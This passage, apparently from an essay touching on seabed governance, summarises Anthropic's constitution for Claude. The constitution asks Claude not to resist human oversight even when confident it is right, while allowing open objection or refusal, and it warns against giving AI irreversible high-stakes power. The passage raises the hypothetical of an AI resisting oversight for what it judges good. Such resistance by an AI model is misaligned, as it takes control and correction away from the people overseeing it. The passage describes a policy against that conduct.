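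Restraint could also come from the system itself. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. It asks Claude not to resist human oversight, even if Claude is confident that resisting would do good, and even if Claude is correct and people might agree if they knew what it knew. Claude may still object openly or refuse to take part. Anthropic accepts that this will lead to worse outcomes in some cases when Claude is right. This is one developer's policy, and publishing it does not show that Claude will always follow it. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people can't take back, which would include the power to divide the seabed for ever.
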